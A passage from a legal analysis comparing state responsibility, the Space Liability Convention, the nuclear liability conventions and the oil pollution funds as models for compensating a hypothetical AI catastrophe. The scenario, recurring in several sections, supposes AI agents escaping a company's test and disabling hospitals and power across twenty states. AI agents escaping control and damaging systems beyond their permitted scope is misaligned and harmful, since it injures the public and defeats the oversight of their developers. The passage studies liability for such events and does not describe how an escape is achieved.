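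A neutral body's finding of responsibility would make denials less convincing, but it would not secure compensation. Five governments blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack, and Russia has not paid any.

### The invented example under this route

On the basic facts, a private company ran the test and nobody ordered the attack, so the conduct is not State A's or State B's under any of the articles on attribution. The twenty states would recover nothing on that basis. They would still have the company's 2 billion dollars and a possible claim that one of the governments failed to prevent the harm.

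If State A's army had instead run the agents in its own laboratory, Articles 4 and 7 would make the escape State A's act, and the claimants could seek the full 10 billion dollars from a government rather than a company with limited assets. They would still have to identify a rule that the accident broke. The ban on intervening in other states' affairs requires coercion, which is hard to find in an accident. The claim might rest on due diligence again, but State A would be in a much weaker position because its own officers ran the test.

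If the army had hired the company to run the test, State A could argue that the agents had escaped its control and that Article 8 did not apply. The claimants would probably again be limited to the company's 2 billion dollars.

Victims would fare worst if an unknown person ran an open-weight model on rented servers in State B. With no company to sue and no insurance, the 2 billion dollars would also be unavailable. The twenty states would recover nothing unless State B's officials knew or should have known about the activity.

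## State liability without fault under the Space Liability Convention

Under the general rules of state responsibility, the twenty injured states recover nothing from a government that broke no rule. The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), in force since September 1972, makes an exception for spacecraft. It requires a state to pay for damage on the ground even if the state took every precaution and a private company owned the spacecraft. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. The convention is the best existing model for a rule that an AI developer's home state must pay whether or not it supervised the company well.

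### Who pays, and for what

Only a "launching state" can be liable, meaning a state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. "Launching" includes attempts, so a rocket that fails on the way up counts as a launch.

A space object can have several launching states. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that has three because Germany and France build it together and launch it from Kazakhstan. Each state is liable to the victims for the full amount, and one that pays can claim contributions from the others. Selling the satellite to a foreign company does not end a launching state's liability. If a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida hit a village abroad, the US government would owe the compensation, and SpaceX would owe nothing under the convention.

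The standard of liability depends on where the damage happens. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, so the claimant has to show only that the object caused the damage. The launching state can reduce what it owes by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, but it loses this defence if its own activities broke international law.

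When one state's object damages another's in space, the launching state pays only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. Von der Dunk writes in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* that the drafters thought people on the ground might lack the technology to work out why a satellite fell, whereas two spacefaring states are on an equal technical footing. Scholars have long criticised the convention for not defining fault.

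The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It sets no ceiling on compensation, which should restore victims to the position they would have been in without the damage. Perry reads the definition as excluding purely economic loss, such as the income a shop loses when none of its property is damaged. The convention does not cover harm to the launching state's own citizens or to foreigners who take part in the launch.

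### How a claim works

Only a state can bring a claim. Normally a government claims for its own nationals. If it does not, the state where the harm happened may claim, and if neither does, the state where the victim permanently lives may do so. A victim whose case no government takes up has no remedy under the convention.

The state presents its claim through diplomatic channels within one year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. It can revise the amount until one year after it knows the full extent of the damage. It does not have to try the launching state's courts first, which could save years, but it cannot pursue a claim for the same damage through both routes at once.

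If a year of negotiation produces no settlement, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. Each side appoints one member, and the two sides choose the chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If one side refuses to name a member, the chair can decide the case alone. The commission should normally reach a decision within a year and must publish it.

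The launching state therefore cannot stop a decision by stalling, but the decision binds the two sides only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. This remedy is weak, but an injured state could not get even a recommendation from the International Court of Justice without the other state's consent.

### Why states agreed to it

Governments accepted liability without fault in the Space Liability Convention but later resisted it when Barbosa proposed it as a general rule. Governments ran nearly all launches when they negotiated the space treaties, so accepting liability mostly meant paying for their own accidents.

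The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted companies to be able to take part (Li 2025, *Autonomizing Outer Space*). They compromised in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which lets companies operate in space if a state authorises and supervises them and accepts responsibility for what they do. Von der Dunk adds that only a few states were expected to have the technology, and that those states seemed able to control any company that joined them.

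The liability convention took almost a decade to negotiate. According to Li, absolute liability was acceptable because spaceflight was dangerous and the launching states had full control of it, received all the benefits, and held the information a victim would need to prove negligence.

It also helped that launches are hard to hide. The Outer Space Treaty already provided for national registries of space objects, and a 1975 convention set up an international register. A claimant with a piece of wreckage had a good chance of finding out whose it was.

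Some of this is true of AI. There are few frontier developers, their largest data centres are easy to see, and they hold most of the evidence. But they are private companies, and governments do not control their tests the way the Soviet Union controlled its satellites.

### Cosmos 954

Perry counts only one use of the convention in more than fifty years. Debris has fallen in other countries, including parts of the American space station Skylab in Australia in 1979, but it has usually done little damage for which a government could claim compensation.

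In September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a reconnaissance satellite powered by a small uranium reactor. It soon malfunctioned. On 24 January 1978 it re-entered the atmosphere and broke up over Canada, dropping radioactive debris on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

The Soviet Union had given no warning. According to Canada's statement of claim, which accompanies the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials later that day that his government had thought any surviving parts might fall near the Aleutian Islands, and that the reactor was designed so that it should have burned up completely. He offered to send specialists. Canada had already accepted American help and instead asked him for immediate answers about the reactor. The Soviet Union supplied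 some in March and more in May.

Canadian and American teams flew over the area with radiation sensors. The debris had spread over 124,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece, and the clean-up continued until October. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. The teams found only about 0.1 percent of the satellite's power source, according to the official estimate in Health Canada's *COSMOS 954*.

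Canada spent almost 14 million Canadian dollars and claimed about 6 million:

| Phase of the operation | Cost (C$) | Claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,000 | 4,414,000 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,922,000 | 1,627,000 |
| Total | 13,970,000 | 6,041,000 |

Canada claimed only the extra costs that the crash had caused. The claim left out regular salaries and the use of government equipment, according to *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. This caution looks sensible now that the International Court of Justice has rejected Costa Rica's claim for its officials' regular salaries. Canada's statement of claim is dated 23 January 1979, one day before the one-year limit.

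The legal basis for Canada's claim was less certain than the facts. The Soviet Union admitted that the debris was its own, and one fragment had Cyrillic writing on it. But the debris had not injured anyone. Canada argued that the radioactive material had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that the country had a duty to clean up to prevent further harm. Perry notes that the cleanup bill could instead be a purely economic loss, which the convention does not cover.

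Canada had also turned down the Soviet specialists. It maintained that refusing them did not affect its right to compensation, and the convention supports that position because it treats assistance as something the injured state may request. A government that refused to let a foreign AI developer's engineers into its hospital networks would want the same rule.

Canada also argued, independently of the convention, that the satellite had violated its sovereignty and that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for very dangerous activities. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, contend that the convention ruled out a separate claim under general law. The absolute liability argument would help victims of an AI catastrophe because it would not need an AI treaty, but no tribunal has ruled on it.

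After three rounds of talks, Canada and the Soviet Union reached a tentative deal in November 1980 and signed it on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars, or 2.55 million US dollars according to *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* (Cohen, 1981). The payment covered 49.7 percent of Canada's claim, but only 21.5 percent of what Canada had spent.

The agreement's three short articles describe the payment as a "full and final settlement of all matters connected with" the satellite's disintegration, and mention neither the convention nor liability. The Soviet Union therefore admitted no legal duty to pay, and whether the convention covers clean-up costs remains unresolved. Neither side asked for a claims commission.

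Li considers the case a success because the two governments could skip the question of fault and negotiate only about the amount. That is probably right, although it is hard to know how much the convention influenced the Soviet Union, because the settlement does not mention it. The case was also about as easy as such a case can be, with one launching state that admitted ownership, one claimant, and a sum that was trivial for a superpower.

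### AI on board spacecraft

The convention already covers one kind of AI catastrophe. If AI agents took control of a satellite and crashed it into a city, the launching state would owe compensation. Perry writes that the state stays liable even when someone else seizes control of the object.

Scholars have paid more attention to spacecraft that use AI to navigate or avoid collisions. Li worries that a state that provided only the launch site could be liable for a decision made by software from another country, while the state that oversaw the software's developer would owe nothing. He proposes widening the definition of "launching state" to include the states and companies that control the AI.

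He also wants to change the rule for damage on the ground. He argues that it may be unfair to hold the launching state automatically liable for decisions an AI makes on its own, and that claimants can now find out more about what went wrong than they could in 1972. He would instead make liability depend on whether there was adequate oversight while the AI was being developed.

This second proposal would bring back the problem that the convention solved, because victims would again have to show what a foreign regulator should have done, using records they do not hold. Autonomy is a reason to keep absolute liability, since negligence is especially hard to prove when nobody can explain the system's decision. Ioana Bratu and colleagues, in an earlier article that Li cites, saw no particular difficulty in applying absolute liability to autonomous spacecraft. Li's concern about fairness between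 the states is reasonable, but the states can address it by claiming contributions from each other after the victims have been paid.

Space law has always assumed that people make the decisions and technology carries them out. Von der Dunk doubts that the concept of a launching state will be adequate if advanced AI changes that, but he leaves the question open.

### Which state would be the "launching state" of an AI system?

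A treaty that copied the convention would need an event to take the place of the launch. There are at least four candidates.

The first is training. The state where a company trains a model can see the data centre and could require a licence. But the harm may come months later, after companies in other countries have adapted the model. Under the space rule, a launching state stays liable after the object changes hands, so the state where an open-weight model was trained would be liable indefinitely for anything anyone did with a copy. Few governments would accept that, and those that did would probably stop their companies from publishing weights.

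Hosting is closer to the harm because agents act from the servers they run on, much as rockets take off from Kazakhstan's launch site. But Kazakhstan knows when a rocket is about to take off, while a government has no such notice of what foreign companies run on rented servers. Developers can also move their work to another country much more easily than a launch company can move its launch pad.

The date of public release is the easiest to establish, but a treaty based on release would not cover the invented example, in which the agents escaped from a test. The space convention covers attempted launches, so an AI treaty could also cover testing.

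The state where the developer has its seat is probably the best candidate for liability. Victims can identify it quickly, and it can license the company, inspect it and make it pay. Von der Dunk notes that space lawyers already treat the activities of a state's own companies as "national activities", wherever they take place. But developers could move to a state outside the treaty. Making the host state jointly liable would reduce the benefit of moving, and the host could protect itself by demanding an indemnity from the developer or its home state.

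Absolute liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims of an AI catastrophe would still have to prove that a particular state's system caused the damage. Canada had fragments of the satellite as evidence, and the Soviet Union had notified the United Nations of the launch. For AI, the equivalent evidence would come from a register of the most capable models and large tests, and from logs linking an agent's actions to a registered operator. The EU's AI Act partly provides this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission of their most capable models. But registration would not help much with open-weight models, since anyone can copy them without registering the copy.

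### Recovering the money from the developer

If only the state pays, the company has less reason to be careful. Perry considers this a serious flaw in the Space Liability Convention, although he accepts that governments are best able to compensate victims.

Although the Space Liability Convention makes the state liable, at least eight countries, including Britain, South Korea and Denmark, let the government recover what it has paid from the private operator. They often cap the amount recovered at the insurance the operator must carry. In the United States, a launch company needs insurance for the maximum probable loss before it can get a licence, and the federal government covers claims above that level up to a further limit.

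A government could regulate AI developers in the same way, by licensing the training and testing of the most capable systems, requiring insurance, and reserving the right to recover any compensation it paid abroad. It would be difficult to decide how much insurance to require. Engineers can estimate the maximum probable loss from a rocket launch using its flight path and the number of people below. Nobody has a comparable method for agents that can reach any computer on the internet, so the figure would probably reflect what insurers were willing to sell.

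Licensing also requires officials who understand the technology. Von der Dunk questions whether governments can still judge private space operators, since the large companies have hired so many of the best engineers. The concern is probably more serious for AI, because governments ran space programmes for decades but have never trained a frontier model.

A state that had to pay regardless of its conduct would still have a reason to regulate, because preventing accidents would save it money.

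### The invented example under this route

The convention as it stands would give the twenty states nothing, because an AI agent on a server is not a space object.

Suppose instead that State A, State B and the twenty injured states had all ratified an AI treaty with the same rules, which made both the developer's home state and the host state liable. The injured states would not need to show that the company was careless, that State A had no law on testing, or that anyone in State B knew about the tests. State A and State B would each owe the full 10 billion dollars. If State A paid it all and then recovered the company's 2 billion, its taxpayers would pay the remaining 8 billion, minus whatever State B contributed.

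The definition of damage could reduce the total. If 4 billion of the losses were income that businesses lost during the power cuts, and the treaty excluded purely economic loss, the claim would fall to 6 billion. The states would also have to argue that a physically intact hospital computer that no longer works counts as damaged property. Hospitals that had ignored known security holes would lose compensation only if this amounted to gross negligence, a more lenient rule than the one in the articles on state responsibility.

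The figure would be much lower if the twenty states claimed the same share of their losses as Canada did and settled for the same fraction of their claims. They would receive about 2.15 billion dollars, only slightly more than the company could have paid by itself. State A could recover 2 billion of that from the company, leaving the public to pay about 150 million. This is only an illustration, since Canada chose to leave more than half of its costs out of its claim, and the twenty states might not.

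Victims would gain the most when an unknown person runs an open-weight model on rented servers in State B. Under the general rules, the victims recover nothing unless officials there knew or should have known. Under this treaty, State B would owe the full 10 billion.

Joint liability could also produce an unfair result. If a claims commission recommended that both states pay and State A, a major power, refused, the injured states would turn to State B. State B might then pay for most of the damage, even if it were a small country that had only rented out data-centre space, and its claim for a contribution from State A would be just as hard to enforce as the injured states' claims.

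## Operator liability and a single court under the Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions

The Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions let victims sue the company that runs the reactor. One court hears every claim, and the other member states must enforce its judgment. Under the Space Liability Convention, by contrast, one government has to persuade another to pay.

Western European states concluded the Paris Convention in 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963 follows the same principles and is open to states worldwide. Later agreements added money for compensation and linked the two systems. Neither convention has been applied to a major accident, because Chernobyl and Fukushima happened in states that belonged to neither.

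### How a claim works

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005) sets out the Paris rules, including changes that states agreed in 2004 but that took effect only in January 2022.

For each nuclear installation, a public authority names an operator in advance, normally the licence holder, and the court must accept that choice. Victims have to prove only that a nuclear incident at the installation caused their damage. The operator is strictly liable, even if it was careful and even if a natural disaster or a terrorist caused the accident. Article 9 exempts the operator if the accident resulted directly from armed conflict, civil war or insurrection, although Tran writes that the convention rejects such an exemption. National law may also reduce a victim's compensation if the victim was grossly negligent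 or caused harm intentionally.

Japan applies the same principle in its domestic law, and a judgment there shows how it helps claimants. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, to pay about 90 million yen to 103 evacuees, whether or not it had been negligent. According to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026), the court rejected the claim against the government because the accident might well have happened even if regulators had used their powers. Claimants who accuse a government of failing to supervise an AI developer could lose for the same reason.

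Because of channelling, victims could not sue the manufacturer of a failed reactor part, even if it had been careless. The operator could recover its payments from the manufacturer only if their contract expressly allowed it. The operator could also recover from an individual who caused the damage on purpose, but not from that person's employer.

The member states gave two reasons for channelling all liability to the operator in their official commentary, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020). Without this rule, every supplier would need insurance against the same accident, which would use up the limited cover available. Victims would also face long disputes over who was to blame. Channelling does not affect state responsibility, so an injured state could still claim that the operator's government had breached its duty to prevent harm.

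The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, which can be used only to compensate nuclear damage. An insurer must give the authorities at least two months' notice before cancelling. If the security is missing or too small, the state where the installation is located must pay the difference, up to at least 700 million euros. An AI treaty with these rules would protect victims against a developer's bankruptcy, at least up to that sum.

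Victims have 30 years from the accident to claim for death or injury and ten years for other damage. National law can add a shorter deadline of at least three years from when they learned, or should have learned, about the damage and who was liable.

### One court for all victims

Normally only the courts of the state where the accident happened can hear claims, and that state must choose a single court for all of them. If courts in several countries could award compensation, their combined awards might exceed the operator's liability limit, or the first court might award all the available money to its own claimants.

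The court may not discriminate by nationality, domicile or residence. Any state may sue on behalf of its nationals or residents if they agree, so a foreign government could bring thousands of claims together. Once the judgment is enforceable, the other member states must enforce it without reopening the case, which is not guaranteed for an ordinary foreign judgment. Compensation must also be able to move freely between member states.

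The convention also covers damage in non-member states that have no nuclear installations, because those states create no nuclear risk for others. Irish victims of an accident at a British plant could therefore claim compensation, but only in Britain. An AI treaty could similarly cover countries without an AI industry, without requiring them to ratify it or contribute money.

### The limits and what they leave uncovered

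The liability limits are part of a bargain between states. Victims give up the right to sue suppliers or to sue in their own courts, and they may lose any damages above the limit. In return, they do not have to prove fault, and insurance backs a judgment that other countries must enforce. States with reactors accept liability to foreigners on terms that insurers can cover.

| Agreement | Who pays | Amount for each accident |
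|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, as amended in 2004 | Operator | At least €700 million |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention, as amended in 2004 | Operator's security, then the installation's state, then all member states | Up to €700 million, €1.2 billion and €1.5 billion in turn |
| Vienna Convention (1963) | Operator | At least $5 million at the 1963 gold price |
| Vienna Convention, as amended in 1997 | Operator, with public money if needed | At least 300 million SDR |
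| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) | Operator and its state, then all member states | 300 million SDR, then a common fund |

At recent exchange rates, 300 million SDR is roughly 400 million dollars. The 700 million euros is a minimum, so a state may cap its operators' liability at that amount, set a higher cap or have no cap. Some Paris states have chosen unlimited liability but require operators to carry only a limited amount of insurance.

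All member states contribute to the last 300 million euros of compensation under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, with 35 percent divided according to the size of their economies and 65 percent according to their reactor capacity. A member with 10 percent of the group's economic output and no reactors would pay 10.5 million euros. If it also had half of the reactor capacity, it would pay 108 million. An AI convention could replace reactor capacity with data-centre capacity, which would largely answer the objection that countries without an AI industry would pay for other people's risks.

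Irish victims could not claim the additional compensation under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which covers damage in member states, so they would share only the operator's money. A government that provides compensation beyond the Brussels total may favour its own citizens.

These sums are small compared with the compensation for the Fukushima accident. According to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026), by July 2026 the company had received 188.9 billion yen under its indemnity contract with the state and 11,546.6 billion yen in grants from a state-backed body. It expected its compensation payments to exceed the combined total by the end of August. That total, 11.7 trillion yen, is about 67 billion euros at 175 yen to the euro. The full Brussels amount would have covered a little over 2 percent of it,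 and the operator's minimum about 1 percent.

Companies and sole proprietors had received 7.4 trillion yen by April 2025, about 65 percent of all permanent compensation, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). The records include decontamination costs.

Japan does not cap operators' liability, and its government had strong political reasons to keep TEPCO solvent and pay its own citizens. A government would have much less reason to spend 67 billion euros on foreigners. A treaty limit that a government might exceed for victims at home may therefore be close to the real maximum for victims abroad. The commentary on the Paris Convention acknowledges that the guaranteed amounts may be inadequate in a catastrophe.

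### Who is outside the system

The Paris and Vienna conventions originally gave little help to victims in each other's member states. The 1988 Joint Protocol lets victims in one system claim under the other. It took effect in 1992 and had 35 parties in July 2024, according to the IAEA's *Joint Protocol Relating to the Application of the Vienna Convention* (2024). Spain joined in August 2025. Britain has signed the protocol but not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Gezamenlijk Protocol betreffende de toepassing van het Verdrag van Wenen*. Czech victims of a British accident therefore could not rely on it and would have to show that Czech law offers equivalent benefits to British victims.

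The Convention on Supplementary Compensation is open to states outside the Paris and Vienna systems. It reserves half of its common fund for damage outside the state where the accident happened. The United States, Japan and Canada have joined it, and the United States secured a clause that let it keep its older domestic liability law. Over half of the world's reactors are in countries that belong to neither the Paris nor the Vienna system. China has joined none of these agreements, and Austria signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it.

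The United States and China, which have the most frontier AI developers, have responded differently to the nuclear liability treaties. The United States has accepted that a foreign court can have sole jurisdiction over a foreign accident, but only under a treaty that protected its own law. Its negotiators would probably ask for a similar clause in an AI treaty. China has not joined, which is a worse sign for an AI treaty because China has a large nuclear industry and several neighbours that an accident could affect.

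### Who would be the operator of an AI system?

The nuclear rules avoid much of the difficulty that Tran sees in dividing liability among the companies behind an AI system, because the authorities name the operator before any accident. An AI treaty could require states to license the largest training runs and tests and to name one company liable for each.

The developer is usually the best choice to bear liability. Unlike a cloud host, it controls the safeguards, and it is more likely to be able to buy insurance than a start-up that adapts the model or a hospital that uses it. But a large company that adapts a model and removes its safeguards should take over the liability.

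When nuclear material is transported, the sender remains liable until another operator accepts liability in writing or takes charge of the material. Only an operator with a direct economic interest in the material may take over liability. This restriction is meant to stop companies from passing liability to an operator in a country with low liability limits just to save on insurance. An AI treaty with the same rule could stop a developer from transferring its liability to a shell company.

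The last operator remains liable for nuclear material that is stolen, lost or abandoned. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would pay for damage done with a stolen model. For open-weight models, the rule would raise the same problem as a copy of the space convention. A liability cap would at least make the risk finite, but insurers might still refuse to cover it.

The Paris Convention also leaves out risks that ordinary law and insurance can handle, such as radioactive materials in medical use. An AI treaty could leave claims over a chatbot's bad medical advice to national courts and cover only frontier systems that could cause very large losses.

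Germany and Austria objected that channelling liability to the operator protects careless companies, and the resulting compromise could also suit AI. Together with Greece, they reserved the right to keep other parties liable, provided that the operator's insurance or the state fully covers those parties. A victim could then sue a careless supplier and have a court establish what it did wrong, although the supplier would not pay. Greece confirmed its reservation in 2021.

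For AI, this would let victims sue a cloud host that had ignored warnings about escaping agents, while the developer's insurance paid the damages. The compromise holds the host accountable but gives it no financial reason to be careful. A better rule might let the developer recover part of the money from a grossly negligent host. That would mean more insurance policies and more lawsuits, but the lawsuits would come only after victims had been paid.

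Tran also asks whether strict liability is appropriate when developers cannot predict or prevent the harm, and whether it would slow down an important industry. The nuclear states justified strict liability by arguing that operators, unlike the public, can take precautions. This is only partly true of AI, because hospitals can fix known security holes, although they cannot inspect a foreign company's tests.

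### What counts as one accident?

Tran expects disputes over how to define an AI incident. The Paris Convention defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin" that causes nuclear damage. The damage must come from radiation linked to an installation or its materials, so hotels that lose guests over a false rumour of a leak get no compensation. States keep a list of their installations, so it is clear which sites the rules cover.

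AI has no equivalent of radiation, so a treaty would have to rely on logs and a register of systems. The phrase "same origin" would suit agents that escape from one test and attack twenty countries. It works less well when a flaw in one model causes failures in thousands of products over several years, because although the flaw is a common origin, each company chose to use the model and may have ignored different warnings.

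The definition of an incident matters because the liability limits apply to each incident. If every country's losses counted as a separate incident, the available money would be many times greater.

### Could one court serve the whole world?

A reactor accident has an obvious location, but an AI attack could be said to happen where the servers are, where the developer gives instructions, or where the hospitals lose their systems. Under the Paris Convention, if nobody can determine where an accident happened, the courts of the state where the operator's installation stands hear the claims. If courts in several member states would qualify, an international tribunal chooses the state most closely related to the accident and most affected by it.

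For AI, the first of these rules would usually require victims to sue in the country of the servers or the developer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that distance may put victims at a disadvantage, but found no other way to keep all claims in one court. Bias is also a risk, because a Chinese or American court would decide how much a national champion owed to foreigners. Other countries would have to accept the result.

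The number of claims would also be a problem. TEPCO had settled about 3.6 million permanent compensation cases by April 2025, most of them without a judge. One court could supervise a claims office and decide disputed cases, but it could not hear millions of claimants from twenty countries. A special international court might be fairer, but states would have to agree on its judges and pay for it.

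### The invented example under this route

The existing nuclear conventions would not cover the damage, because radiation did not cause it. If all 22 states had instead joined an AI treaty with the Paris and Brussels rules, and the company were the designated operator, victims would not have to prove that the company was careless.

If the escape counted as one incident and the company's liability was capped at the minimum, 1.5 billion euros would be available. At 1.15 dollars to the euro, that is about 1.7 billion dollars, or 17 cents for each dollar of loss. Victims would get 20 cents if they divided the company's 2 billion dollars in proportion to their losses. The treaty would provide less because the cap would let the company keep about 1.2 billion dollars. But the treaty payment would be far more certain, and the first states to win in court could not take everything.

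With unlimited liability, victims could also claim the remaining 1.2 billion dollars. They would then recover about 2.9 billion in total, or 29 cents on the dollar.

If each of the twenty countries instead counted as a separate incident, the average loss would be 500 million dollars per incident, below the operator's minimum liability of about 805 million. Victims would be entitled to the full 10 billion if every country's loss were close to that average. The company could pay 2 billion, and the state that licensed it would have to guarantee the other 8 billion. Any government would want to settle what counts as one incident before signing.

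If an unknown person had run an open-weight model on rented servers, there would be no designated operator and victims would recover nothing. If the treaty kept the original developer liable, as the Paris Convention keeps the nuclear operator liable for stolen material, victims would again recover 17 percent of their losses.

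## Compensation funds under the oil pollution conventions

Under the oil conventions, when a tanker spills oil and the shipowner's insurance is not enough, companies that receive oil by sea pay the rest, up to a ceiling. The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, which member states govern from London, have run this system since 1978. Under the nuclear conventions, governments top up the operator's money instead.

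According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), 145 states had joined the 1992 Civil Liability Convention by March 2025, and 122 of them had also joined the 1992 Fund Convention. A similar convention for chemicals and other hazardous cargo is not yet in force.

### How a claim moves through the layers

If oil from a tanker ruins a fishing harbour, the fishermen can sue the ship's registered owner, or its insurer directly, in their own country's courts, whatever the tanker's flag or the owner's nationality. Under the Paris Convention, by contrast, victims of a nuclear accident normally have to sue in the country where the reactor stands.

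The owner is strictly liable unless it proves that the damage resulted from war or a grave natural disaster, or was caused wholly by either a third party's sabotage or the authorities' failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids. The convention bars claims against the crew, the charterer, the ship's operator and salvors.

A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, the heavy kind that does not evaporate quickly, must have insurance. Ships from non-member states also need a certificate of insurance to enter or leave a member's port.

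The owner's liability depends on the size of the ship. Two funds add money above that limit, and each ceiling in the table includes the layers before it:

| Layer | Who pays | Total available for each spill |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 Civil Liability Convention | Shipowner and insurer | 4.51 to 89.77 million SDR ($6 million to $119 million) |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in member states | 203 million SDR ($270 million) |
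| Supplementary Fund (2003 protocol) | Oil receivers in states that joined this layer | 750 million SDR ($997 million) |

If a tanker of 100,000 gross tons caused 800 million SDR of damage, its owner would be liable for about 64 million SDR. The 1992 Fund would add 139 million and the Supplementary Fund 547 million, so victims would recover 94 percent of their losses. In a country that belonged to the 1992 Fund but not the Supplementary Fund, they would recover 25 percent.

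The owner loses its right to limit liability only if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result. The 1992 Fund also pays when the owner has a valid defence, or when neither the owner nor its insurer can pay, so victims of sabotage can still recover compensation. The Fund does not pay for damage from acts of war or spills from warships, or when claimants cannot prove that the oil came from a tanker.

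Fishermen and seaside hotels can claim lost income, which Perry thinks the space convention excludes. Compensation for environmental damage is limited to lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration.

### Who pays in

Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a calendar year must contribute to the Fund, whether a private company or a public body. It does not matter where the ship loaded the oil. Governments report the receivers' names and quantities to the Fund, which invoices the receivers directly. A government does not have to cover unpaid bills unless it has agreed to.

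The Fund raises most of its compensation money after a spill. Each year an assembly of the member states sets a levy to cover the payments it expects. A general fund covers administration and the first 4 million SDR of each incident, and the assembly creates a separate account for anything above that.

In June 2024 the tanker Marine Honour spilled about 400 cubic metres of fuel oil in Singapore. That November the Fund's assembly approved a levy of 40 million pounds, with 30 million due by March 2025 and the rest only if necessary. The first instalment came to about 2 pence per tonne of oil received, so a refinery that had received 10 million tonnes would have paid about 199,000 pounds. If money is left over, the Fund returns it, as it did with 7.3 million pounds after an earlier spill in South Korea.

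Shipowners and oil receivers have argued over who should bear the cost. Under voluntary agreements, shipowners reimburse the 1992 Fund for spills from small tankers, up to a total of 20 million SDR, and would repay half of any Supplementary Fund payments. The agreements call for a correction if either industry bears more than 60 percent of the cost. According to the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025), a 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86 percent, but nobody acted because the South Korean case was still open. The next review is due in 2026.

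### How the Fund assesses claims

The Fund's staff of fewer than thirty handles spills that can produce tens of thousands of claims. The Fund usually opens a local claims office with the ship's insurer and hires experts to estimate losses. After the tanker Princess Empress sank off the Philippines in February 2023, the office registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry. By the end of 2025, 36,873 of them had received a payment and 3,503 had been rejected, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

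After another Philippine spill, from the Terranova in 2024, fisheries experts studied catches and markets in the affected provinces, and assessors used their findings to value individual claims. An AI fund could similarly estimate a typical daily loss for clinics and shops that lost power, and apply it to everyone in the same position. This would be much easier for small claimants than producing the kind of invoices the International Court of Justice demanded from Costa Rica.

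Standard estimates also make false claims easier to spot, but the Fund still has to fight some in court. After a 2006 spill in the Philippines, 967 fishermen sued, and it emerged that their lawyer was supplying false data. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*, a report on the Funds' October 2022 meetings, describes their case as still unresolved.

### The Prestige and pro-rating

If accepted claims exceed the ceiling, the Fund pro-rates them, which means that it pays every claimant the same percentage of its loss.

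The Prestige broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which reached France and Portugal. Compensation was then capped at 135 million SDR, or 171.5 million euros. *Prestige payments limited*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reports that the Fund limited payments to 15 percent of losses early in the case, and that France's environment minister condemned the decision on television as premature.

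The Fund's caution turned out to be justified. In December 2018, Spain's Supreme Court valued the damage, and after corrections the total came to 1,439 million euros. Of this, 885 million was for pollution damage and 554 million was for purely environmental and moral damage, which the Fund does not cover. The IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025) gives the final level of payment as 15.22 percent.

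Claimants in the Spanish proceedings received 2.57 percent of their losses from the shipowner's insurer and 12.65 percent from the Fund, for a total of 15.22 percent. The ceiling was about 19 percent of the Spanish award, but these claimants received less, apparently because the Fund's money also had to cover claims in France and Portugal.

The Fund had paid about 121 million euros before 2019, but the Spanish court distributed the last 51.7 million only in November 2019, 17 years after the spill. The court also held the insurer liable up to its policy limit of 1 billion dollars, although the insurer had deposited only 22.8 million euros, its limit under the convention. In August 2025 the Fund was still suing in a French court to recover money from the American company that had inspected the ship.

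The French government promised that its own claim would be paid last, which allowed the Fund to raise its payments to many private French claimants to 30 percent of their losses. An AI treaty could make this a standing rule, so that hospitals and households are paid before governments.

The Supplementary Fund did not exist in 2002. Its ceiling would cover most of a Prestige-sized award today.

### What the funds have paid

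The IOPC Funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents since 1978 and paid 823 million pounds in compensation, an average of less than 5.5 million pounds per incident. Shipowners and their insurers have paid a great deal in addition. The Supplementary Fund has never had to pay for a spill.

The funds' record shows that states can run an industry-financed scheme for decades and pay claimants without a trial in most cases. It is much weaker evidence of how such a scheme would handle a catastrophe, because everything the funds have paid in 47 years comes to about 1.1 billion dollars (at 1.33 dollars to the pound), or 11 percent of the loss in the hypothetical example.

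### Uninsured and sanctioned tankers

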